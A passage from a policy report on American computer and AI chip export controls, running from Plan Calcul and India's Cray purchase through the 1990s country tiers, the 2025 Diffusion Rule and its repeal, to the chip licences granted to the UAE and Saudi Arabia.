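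France's best-known response was Plan Calcul, a state programme to build up a national computer industry, which President de Gaulle approved in July 1966. Its motives included the American refusal and General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, the largest French computer maker. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, found that the state had hoped to keep some distance from the industry but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

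Plan Calcul was a poor substitute for the machines that the CEA could not buy. It aimed mainly at mid-sized business computers, and its plans for a very large one remained vague, according to Mounier-Kuhn. Its national champion, CII, began by building computers under licence from an American company. The government spent more than $100 million in the first five years, and in 1976 CII merged into Honeywell-Bull, which had an American parent. Meanwhile, the CEA's weapons division was still asking Washington for a CDC 7600.

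### India's weather computer

India asked for a supercomputer in the mid-1980s to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on a slower one. American officials worried that India could also use it to design nuclear weapons, a plausible concern because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. They also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

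The United States and India spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and be able to make surprise inspections, but it reportedly dropped both demands after India objected that they infringed its sovereignty. India had some bargaining power because it could also consider a Japanese model. But Washington had anticipated this, and in November 1986 it agreed with Japan on ground rules for competing over the sale.

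India wanted the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors. In October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records a minister telling parliament that Washington did not consider the larger model "releasable", but that the smaller one used identical processors and met India's needs. The conditional licence for the XMP-14 was still a concession, because Cray had previously sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

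The weather centre, NCMRWF, says it inaugurated its Cray on 25 March 1989. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* reports that the machine remained under direct American security until 1994. These safeguards seem to have limited its use. Indian scientists who wanted to run urgent calculations for a light combat aircraft and for missiles were turned away, according to a Times of India report cited in Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993). Excluding the aircraft was awkward because India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, had named it alongside the supercomputer as a symbol of technological cooperation between the two countries in a letter to President Reagan (National Security Archive, 1987).

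A second sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990, but American agencies spent two years arguing over how to keep it from being used for weapons. The United States wanted Cray staff stationed at the institute, which India would not accept, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then the design was so old that Cray could not find another buyer, and the company used the machine to test spare parts. The United States never denied the licence, so the case counts as a delay on the scale, although the result was the same as a refusal.

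India had already started to build its own computer. The government put up $10 million, the price of the Cray, and within three years its engineers produced PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, readily available processors. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and cost $350,000. It had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

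Both sides of the American debate thought PARAM proved them right. A Cray manager complained that the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which campaigned against such exports, replied that India's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. Later evidence somewhat supports Milhollin, at least on the technology. PARAM's power was theoretical, and a program had to be divided among many processors to use it. When engineers moved the weather centre's forecasting program from the Cray to PARAM, it ran unreliably, according to a former PARAM engineer who had joined Cray's parent company. PARAM's director answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that his machine had still met the benchmarks.

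The customers were less divided. In 1996 India's main nuclear research centre told Martin and Raghuram that it had long been planning to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs, although it had built its own supercomputers. Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* described PARAM's makers competing with Cray for the weather centre's next order. The weather centre acquired Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017.

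### The country tiers of the 1990s

The Clinton administration replaced much of this case-by-case bargaining with a general system, announced in October 1995 and in force from January 1996. The system placed each country in one of four tiers, and whether a computer needed a licence depended on its speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, MTOPS measured a machine's theoretical performance and took account of the length of the numbers it worked on.

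| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, Israel, Egypt, Pakistan, China, Russia | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for all |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Sales almost entirely barred |

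The tiers followed alliances no more closely than the AI chip rules do. South Korea, a treaty ally, was in tier 2. Israel and Egypt, both major non-NATO allies, were in tier 3 with China and Russia. All five countries in the November 2026 rule were in tier 2, so this is the second time they have been in the middle category of an American computer control. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries similarly.

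Israel was in tier 3 because it had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and probably had nuclear weapons. *Fire Sale*, a 1995 opinion piece in The New York Times, argued against looser controls for Israel, India and Pakistan, noting that none of them had signed the treaty. The US government had restricted computer sales to Israel before the tiers existed, despite the two countries' alliance. In 1989 it refused Cray a licence to supply the Technion, a university in Haifa, because of the research done there, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

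The new system relaxed the controls on Israel. An American interagency group had voted against selling a Cray to a secret Israeli military site, where nobody could check how it was used. The new rules then dropped the security plan requirement for computers below 7,000 MTOPS. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reported that the sale could go ahead, although American staff still could not enter the site.

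The government soon had to change the thresholds again. In 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and advertised it with footage of tanks surrounding the machine. The government raised the thresholds repeatedly and in 2001 merged tier 2 into tier 1, which ended the special limits on South Korea and Brazil after five years. By early 2002 the threshold for tier 3 was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers, or a doubling about every 15 months. The United States stopped using MTOPS in 2006.

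### How far the old cases apply to AI chips

A country that cannot get American AI chips today is more like France in 1965 than India in 1990. France had no other source for a computer as fast as the CDC 6600, while India could at least discuss a purchase with the Japanese and soon had its own machine. American controls cover most of the leading AI chips, wherever they are made. China's chipmakers are the obvious alternative, if they have chips to spare and the buyer is willing to depend on them.

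India's PARAM supercomputer would also be harder to repeat. The United States controlled complete supercomputers in the 1980s, but the processors inside PARAM were on open sale, so Indian engineers could build a restricted machine from unrestricted parts. The AI controls apply to the processors themselves. A country that wanted to replace them would have to design its own chips and find a factory to make them. It could then have trouble getting materials, as South Korean chipmakers did when Japan tightened controls on chemicals in 2019. The remaining workaround is to combine many weaker machines, as Kissinger expected the French to do. This works for AI too, but it takes more electricity and engineering.

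The purpose of the controls has changed. The United States restricted computer sales to France, India and Israel mainly because of what those countries might do with the machines themselves, whereas it restricts chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of what Chinese companies might do with chips located there. The nearest precedent is the fear in 1986 that India would let the Soviet Union have its Cray supercomputer, which was only part of the American case for restrictions. This difference should make restrictions on today's partners easier to lift, because a data centre can turn away Chinese customers more easily than a state can give up a nuclear weapons programme. However, a cloud company with 20,000 chips and customers who log in from abroad is much harder to supervise than a single Cray in New Delhi, which American security staff could watch over.

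Fixed thresholds are likely to be a problem again. The TPP limit has not changed since 2023, while Nvidia's chips have become several times as powerful. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, already exceeds the limit. In the 1990s, ordinary computers caught up with the limits and the US government raised them, largely because American companies were losing sales of products that nobody considered dangerous. The pressure to raise the limit is weaker now because the most advanced AI chips are still specialised and expensive. But if the threshold stays the same, a licence requirement that now covers a Thai company's data centre could also cover its office computers in a few years.

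## Worldwide quotas and licences that were never enforced

The country tiers of the 1990s limited the power of the computers an American company could sell to a friendly state, but not the number. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule), which limited quantity as well. It capped the AI computing power that companies in most countries could buy, including those in 19 of the United States' 31 NATO allies.

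Two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In early 2026 it drafted its own worldwide licensing scheme, then withdrew it within weeks. There is no public record of either scheme preventing a foreign buyer from getting any chips. They matter mainly as evidence that two administrations were willing to consider restricting chip exports to allies.

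### Three tiers of countries

By default, the Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the more powerful AI chips, such as the H100, anywhere in the world. Most of its other chip provisions either exempted some buyers or set out how officials should treat applications from the rest. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policies as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divides the world into three groups, which lawyers call tiers.

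The first tier was the United States and 18 others. Ten were EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company headquartered in one of these places could receive chips in any of them without a licence.

The third tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists more than 20 of them. Officials kept their existing presumption of denial for this tier. Every other country was in the middle tier, where officials would presume approval until the country reached its quota and then switch to a "policy of denial".

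*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet released with the rule, slightly overstated buyers' freedom when it said that no restrictions applied to chip sales to the 18. A first-tier buyer had to sign a statement that, without American permission, it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed AI models. Once a buyer's total reached about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the statement to BIS. A German cloud company could therefore buy as many chips as it liked, but the US government had some control over which customers it could supply.

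BIS set all the limits in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so dividing a limit by that number converts it into H100s. The table also gives the limits in B300s, which are nearly four times as powerful by this measure.

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) | B300s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 |
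| The same country with a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| One approved national buyer in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 84,400 |

The 50,000 quota was a total for three years. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it wanted to give industry predictability, but a fixed quota is poorly suited to such a fast-growing market. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, it will be about 11 times as large at the start of 2027 as it was at the start of 2025. If a country had used up its quota early, its share of the world total would have shrunk accordingly.

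Every middle-tier country also had the same basic quota. Malta, with about half a million people, could have received as many chips as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

### How the limits would have worked in Poland

Poland is a NATO ally and an EU member. Before the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could normally send AI chips to a Polish company without a licence.

If the rule had gone ahead, a university in Warsaw could have ordered 1,000 H100s in the summer of 2025 without the seller needing a licence, because the order would have been below 1,700 chips. The seller would still have had to get a signed statement from the university and notify BIS before shipping, as for any shipment above roughly 200 H100s. The university could then have bought about 700 more that year without a licence. In the regulatory text, the limit covers everything a buyer receives in a year from all sellers, although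 the White House described it as an exemption for small "orders". The limit applies to the ultimate parent company, so a large company could not have got round it by ordering through subsidiaries.

Now suppose that BIS approved a Polish cloud company's application for 30,000 H100s. Poland would have 20,000 left in its national quota, because the university's chips did not count against it. Unless BIS raised the quota, a second company that asked for 25,000 could expect to be refused at least 5,000 of them, and every later applicant until the end of 2027 could expect a refusal too.

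Poland's government could have doubled the quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A company could also apply to become a "national validated end user", an approved buyer with its own allowance in a particular country. The allowance started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose every quarter, to 100,000 at the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS explained that chips for approved buyers did not count against the national quota. One company's approval could therefore also have left more of the quota for its competitors.

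But the requirements for approval were demanding. The Polish company would have had to show that it did not depend on Chinese AI chips or on certain Chinese network equipment. It would have had to meet American government security standards, including a ban on windows in the server area, report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year, and open its records to American officials. According to the guidelines for approved buyers, a middle-tier company qualified only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, although another passage said that the US government "may" seek assurances first. On the stricter reading, a company that met every security standard could still have failed to qualify because its government had not yet reached an arrangement.

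Companies from first-tier countries, including American cloud companies, could apply for "universal" approval. This let them place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, such as Poland, and up to 25% in all countries outside the first tier combined. An approved company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put the equivalent of 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times the basic quota for all the unapproved buyers there.

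Polish researchers might therefore have found plenty of computing power to rent. The rule would mainly have restricted Polish companies' ability to own it, including abroad, since a Polish company building a data centre in Germany could not use the first-tier exemption either. Alper and Nellis, who covered the later draft for Reuters, described the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to keep much of the world's AI construction in the United States and to route most purchases through a few American cloud companies. The White House was fairly open about the first aim, referring in its fact sheet to "keeping frontier training at home". American companies with universal approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

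### The allies in the middle tier

Seventeen of the 27 EU members were in the middle tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Fourteen of these are NATO allies, as are Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, which were also in the tier. The tier also included Israel, a major non-NATO ally, and the Philippines and Thailand, which have defence treaties with the United States. Ireland, which is neutral, was in the first tier.

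The White House said the 18 protected technology well and had technology industries that fit American interests. That is a sensible reason to include the Netherlands and Taiwan, which make machines and chips the United States needs, but it doesn't explain why Spain qualified and Portugal did not.

The division was especially awkward for the EU, whose members trade with one another as a single market. Under the rule, a Polish company would have needed American permission to buy chips from a distributor in Germany. On the day the rule came out, the European Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič objected in a joint statement. They said they were concerned about the limits on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also criticised the decision.

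American companies also complained. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the quotas would make customers in middle-tier countries doubt their supply and push them towards Chinese technology. Microsoft had an interest in opposing the quotas because it wanted to sell to those customers, but a buyer planning a data centre for ten years would have had reason to worry about a quota that BIS had set for only three.

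The rule would have partly eased controls on some countries. Exporters had needed a licence since 2023 for every H100 they sent to Jordan or Vietnam, and the rule would have exempted small orders. The White House presented this exemption as an improvement on the status quo, which was true for Jordan but not for Portugal, where exporters had not needed a licence.

### The security argument for quotas

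BIS gave its reasons in the rule's preamble, the start of which is in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). American intelligence and homeland security officials had concluded that advanced AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. They also expected such models to support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. But BIS accepted that the models could bring large benefits if approved companies used them under secure conditions.

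These reasons for controlling powerful AI do not by themselves justify a quota for Portugal. BIS's more specific aim was to limit the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters (groups of chips that work together as one computer). Reviewing orders one at a time does not do this very well. Twenty orders of 5,000 chips may each look harmless, yet together they could supply a cluster powerful enough to train a leading model. They could also leave so many chips in a country that a few thousand could go to China unnoticed. A national cap addresses both problems, and it gives companies a reason to accept strict security standards in return for a larger allowance.

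The argument is reasonable for countries where smuggling is likely or data centres are poorly protected. It is weaker for the quotas BIS set, because their size did not depend on how secure a country was. Estonia got the same basic quota as Vietnam. BIS could have put every EU member in the first tier and relied on buyers' signed statements to keep chips out of China, as it did for Germany. It would then have had less influence over where the next large data centres were built, and that influence seems to have been one of its aims.

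### Twenty-two months on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS said the delay would let companies study the rule and comment on it. The delay also left the next administration to decide whether to enforce the rule. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to start preparing at once, arguing that the policy aims behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials".

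On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, whose policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, quotes the department as saying that the rule had also hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster noted that industry, allies and partners had all been protesting. The comment period was not due to close until 15 May, and the Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* records 67 public comments.

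The announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) that the department had published two versions of its press release. In one it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

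GAO had taken up the question because Senator Warren asked whether the press release was itself a rule, which the department would have had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department replied that it was only explaining to the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, finding that a blanket decision not to enforce a regulation changes companies' rights and obligations, and that the department should have submitted the press release to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO confirmed that BIS had not done so. A Polish company's freedom to buy American chips therefore depended for a year and a half on a press release of doubtful legal standing. This probably mattered little in practice, since the government showed no sign of changing its mind about the quotas.

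BIS repealed the quotas on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that imposed licence requirements on Thailand and four other countries. In its press release, BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a measure on remote access and did not mention the repeal. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, writes that the repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas, the approval scheme for data centres and the controls on AI models themselves. Morrison Foerster found that BIS had kept a licence exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so Gayed's statement that BIS repealed the entire rule is not quite right.

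BIS abolished the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders together with its quotas, although Gayed called the repeal one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. The rule would have capped Thailand at 50,000 H100s but let a Thai university buy 1,000 without a licence. There is now no fixed limit on how many chips Thailand may receive, but the seller has to apply for a licence to supply those 1,000.

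### The draft of early 2026

The Trump administration had promised to replace the Diffusion Rule with something simpler. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda described the rule as a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology securely.

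A week later Alper and Nellis reported on a document setting out the rules that officials were debating. It had no first tier, so companies in Britain and Japan would have needed licences like everyone else. The terms depended on how many chips the buyer wanted:

- For fewer than 1,000 chips, an exporter could still need a licence. It could avoid this by monitoring the chips after the sale, provided that the buyer ran software to stop them from being linked into a cluster.
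- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give the United States assurances.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American export control officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering a demand that the buyer's country invest in AI data centres in the United States or give security guarantees.

The reported terms were clearly worse for Japan than the Diffusion Rule, which had exempted Japanese companies. Poland would not have faced a national quota like the one that would have stopped its companies at 50,000 H100s, but small orders could have needed licences, and a very large project might have required Polish money for American data centres. If officials meant physical chips, as the reported wording suggests, the top threshold of 200,000 would also have been higher than it looks, because 200,000 B300s equal about 760,000 H100s in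 total processing performance.

Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help the government deal with smuggling to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were "overly broad" and worried that the administration wanted them for bargaining with allies rather than for security.

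Khan had served in the administration whose approach the draft abandoned, so he was not neutral. But the investment demand supports his view. Unlike inspections and government assurances, Japanese investment in a data centre in Texas does not make it harder to divert chips from a data centre in Japan.

The Commerce Department replied on X that it was discussing new rules, but that they would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. It said it wanted to promote secure exports of American technology and follow the model of its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. This was a fair reply to the charge that the department was reviving the Diffusion Rule, but it hardly answered Khan, because it confirmed that the department saw investment as part of the model.

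The US withdrew the rule from White House review on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the official notice gave no reason and that an administration official called the discussions preliminary. That description is odd, because BIS had submitted the text as a final rule 15 days earlier. But the review exists partly so that other parts of the government can object, and perhaps some did. The administration has not said who wanted the rule withdrawn or whether allies had complained.

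### What the two schemes show about intent

The Diffusion Rule is good evidence that the Biden administration was willing to put limits on its allies. BIS published more than 40 pages on it in the Federal Register, worked out quarterly allowances up to 2027 and set up a public dashboard to track how much of its quota each country had used, which is work that officials do not do for show. But they also knew that another administration would have to enforce the quotas and answer the complaints, which made it easier to announce them. The rule does not show how BIS would have treated a Polish application once the quota ran out. BIS could have raised the quota, approved Polish buyers quickly or moved Poland into the first tier, and all three would have been easier than refusing an ally's flagship project.

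The 2026 draft is weaker evidence, because the administration never published it and it is unclear how many senior officials supported it. It does show that the department that complained of "second-tier status" did not object to licences for allies as such, since ten months later it was discussing licences for all of them. Gibson Dunn was wrong about the quotas but correctly predicted that some of the motives would outlast Biden.

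Both schemes remained threats, the first step on the scale from threat to refusal. Even as a threat, the Diffusion Rule gave buyers a good reason to hurry. BIS counted only licensed chips against the quotas, and exporters did not yet need licences for countries such as Poland, so chips that arrived there before 15 May 2025 would have needed no licence and used up no quota. Shipments already on their way on that date had until 16 June to arrive on the same terms.

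It is unknown whether many buyers did hurry. The best test would be to compare monthly deliveries to Poland or Portugal before and after May 2025, but the United States does not publish deliveries by country, and Nvidia's billing data are no substitute. Even a clear rise in early 2025 would be hard to interpret, because demand for AI chips was growing nearly everywhere.

There is similarly little evidence about investment. Gayed writes that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States, but names none. A cloud company may well have chosen Spain over Portugal for a data centre in the spring of 2025 because Spain had no quota, and if so it had no reason to announce it. But the uncertainty about quotas lasted only four months, and a large data centre takes much longer to plan and build. Any effect on investment was therefore probably small, except perhaps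 for projects that needed a decision that spring.

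## Licences exchanged for investment and promises: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

When the Commerce Department defended its draft worldwide scheme in March 2026, it cited its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as the model. Those agreements grew out of a licence requirement that BIS enforced, unlike the Biden quotas. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to either country, and US officials can withhold it until the buyer or the buyer's government offers something in return. The United States first wanted the Gulf states to break with Chinese suppliers and improve their security. In 2025 it also wanted them to invest in American data centres.

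American law forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. A promise to invest is presumably not a fee, because the money goes to American projects rather than to the government, but the two may differ little for the buyer.

### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi that builds data centres and holds stakes in many technology firms. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company had invested in Chinese technology firms and filled its data centres with Chinese equipment, and American officials suspected it of ties to blacklisted Chinese companies.

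The Washington Institute, an American think tank, traces the pressure on G42 to at least June 2023, when White House officials reportedly raised concerns with Sheikh Tahnoun. That was before Nvidia disclosed the first licence requirement for parts of the Middle East. Later in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 reached an understanding with BIS that it would pare back its presence in China or face "potentially punitive measures". The licence requirement was therefore only part of the American leverage. Putting G42 on the Entity List, for example, would have hurt it far more than a slow licence.

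Much of what outsiders know about G42's side of the bargain comes from CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which is based on a visit by American scholars in late 2024. A G42 representative told them that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and in the hardware makers xFusion and Honor in November 2023. It had also scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one representative admitted that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had explained the choice to the Financial Times in December 2023, saying, "We cannot work with both sides."

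In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was to join G42's board, according to a Bloomberg story in AJOT. They also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the two companies. They drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

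G42's break with China may have been incomplete. CSIS noted that G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. China has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment but did not publicly object in this case, and the CSIS scholars wondered whether China and the UAE had a private understanding. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40% of G42's data-centre business as of 2021, was still signing agreements with Huawei in 2024.

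The removal of the hardware is the better-supported claim, since Microsoft officials told the scholars that their own staff had watched it happen, although Microsoft had an interest in vouching for its partner. The removal also matters more, because Huawei equipment inside a data centre could give China access to it, whereas an Emirati fund's ownership of ByteDance shares does not give ByteDance any computing power. But the transfer to Lunate suggests that the UAE wanted to satisfy Washington while harming its relations with China as little as possible.

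### Licences slow down in 2024

Under the 2023 review policy, officials were supposed to presume approval for the Gulf states, but G42's concessions did not bring chips quickly. By the end of May 2024, American officials had for several weeks delayed or not answered applications for large shipments, including some for customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to a second Bloomberg story in AJOT. They were reviewing the security implications of AI development in the region and had not set an end date for the review or defined a "large" shipment.

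Bloomberg's unnamed sources said officials wanted time to work out a strategy, including who should manage and guard the data centres. The Commerce Department did not deny the delays and said it carried out "extensive due diligence" with other agencies. Some of the talks seem to have been in person, since Thea Kendler, the department's head of export administration, visited the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait that month.

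Saudi Arabia's dealings with Chinese technology companies complicated the American review and gave officials a reason to wait, whatever the Saudis intended. Al-Monitor (2024) reported that Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had just agreed to build a research centre in Riyadh, and that a Saudi state-linked fund was investing in a Chinese rival to OpenAI. The Saudis may have seen these deals as ordinary business or as a reminder that they had alternatives.

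The delay cost Nvidia less than it would have later, because all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan accounted for only 13.9% of its quarterly sales in mid-2023 (The Jakarta Post, 2023). The Gulf buyers lost more because they had money and electricity but no other source of comparable chips.

Microsoft obtained licences before the Biden administration left office. CSIS describes an approval in late 2024 for H100s for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. The approval required strict security, and there is no sign that anyone had to promise investment in the United States. Washington was thus willing to let chips into the UAE if an American company ran them.

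### The agreements of May 2025

The UAE changed its offer after President Trump returned to office. In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoun went to Washington, partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips, and the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the pledge helped the UAE's case.

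They also described a draft agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Over the life of the deal, G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it.

On 15 May the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It is to have 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the consortium, and the first 1-gigawatt computing cluster is called Stargate UAE. Saudi Arabia was negotiating its own agreement and had pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States.

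David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that China was catching up fast and that the country that built its "partner ecosystem" fastest would win. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted safeguards in place before any more agreements were made. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever fully separate from China.

### Six months without chips for G42

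No chip licences were issued at the ceremony in Abu Dhabi. In July 2025 administration officials reportedly stalled the UAE deal, according to the policy newsletter *United Arab Emirates*. Microsoft was the first company to receive licences, in September, under what it called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". It announced them on 3 November.

G42 still had no direct access to the best chips. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* reported that Brad Smith, asked whether G42 would get any, said he thought that would be "part of G42's future". He called the Microsoft licence a "first step" in an interview for Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025).

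President Trump had said that Nvidia's top chips would not leave the United States, but his Commerce Department had already licensed some of them for the UAE, as the Associated Press reported in *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

On 19 November the department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 processor with one of its general-purpose chips. The decision came hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum in Washington, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

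### Chips announced, licensed and delivered

The sources count chips in different units. Microsoft uses the A100, an older chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, a little under a third of an H100's. Its 60,400 "A100 equivalents" therefore equal about 19,000 H100s, or perhaps 5,000 to 7,500 actual GB300s, depending on how Microsoft did the conversion. A GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H100 if it contains one B300.

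| Buyer | Planned | Licensed | Delivered, according to public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | A share of about 400,000 chips a year for American companies | 21,500 A100-equivalents under Biden and 60,400 in September 2025 (about 26,000 H100s in total) | 21,500 A100-equivalents (about 6,800 H100s) by November 2025 |
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year until 2027 | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 (about 133,000 H100s); no licence needed since July 2026 | No figure |
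| Humain | 600,000 chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 (about 133,000 H100s) | No figure |

The planned figures for the UAE come from the May 2025 draft, and the final numbers may differ. G42's licence, granted six weeks before the end of 2025, covered about a third of the chips that the draft would have given the company for that year alone. Humain's licence covered less than 6% of the 600,000 chips that the company had announced earlier that day it would buy.

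The comparison with the Diffusion Rule also looks different for licences than for plans. The rule would have let an approved national buyer have about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and the licence that G42 actually received was worth only about a third more. (G42 might never have qualified as an approved buyer, of course.)

Deliveries after that are hard to track. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install around 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large-scale deployments from mid-2027. It is unclear whether these are part of the 35,000 already authorised. Most of the planned Saudi capacity, 50 of 84 megawatts, is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

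EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, were still due to start operating in 2026. If each of G42's chips needs as much power as those in Humain's plan, 35,000 of them would use a little over half of that capacity. Aleria, a smaller Emirati company, may have moved faster. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* appeared in August 2026, but Aleria's expansion includes a data centre in the United States, so some of the chips may be outside the Gulf.

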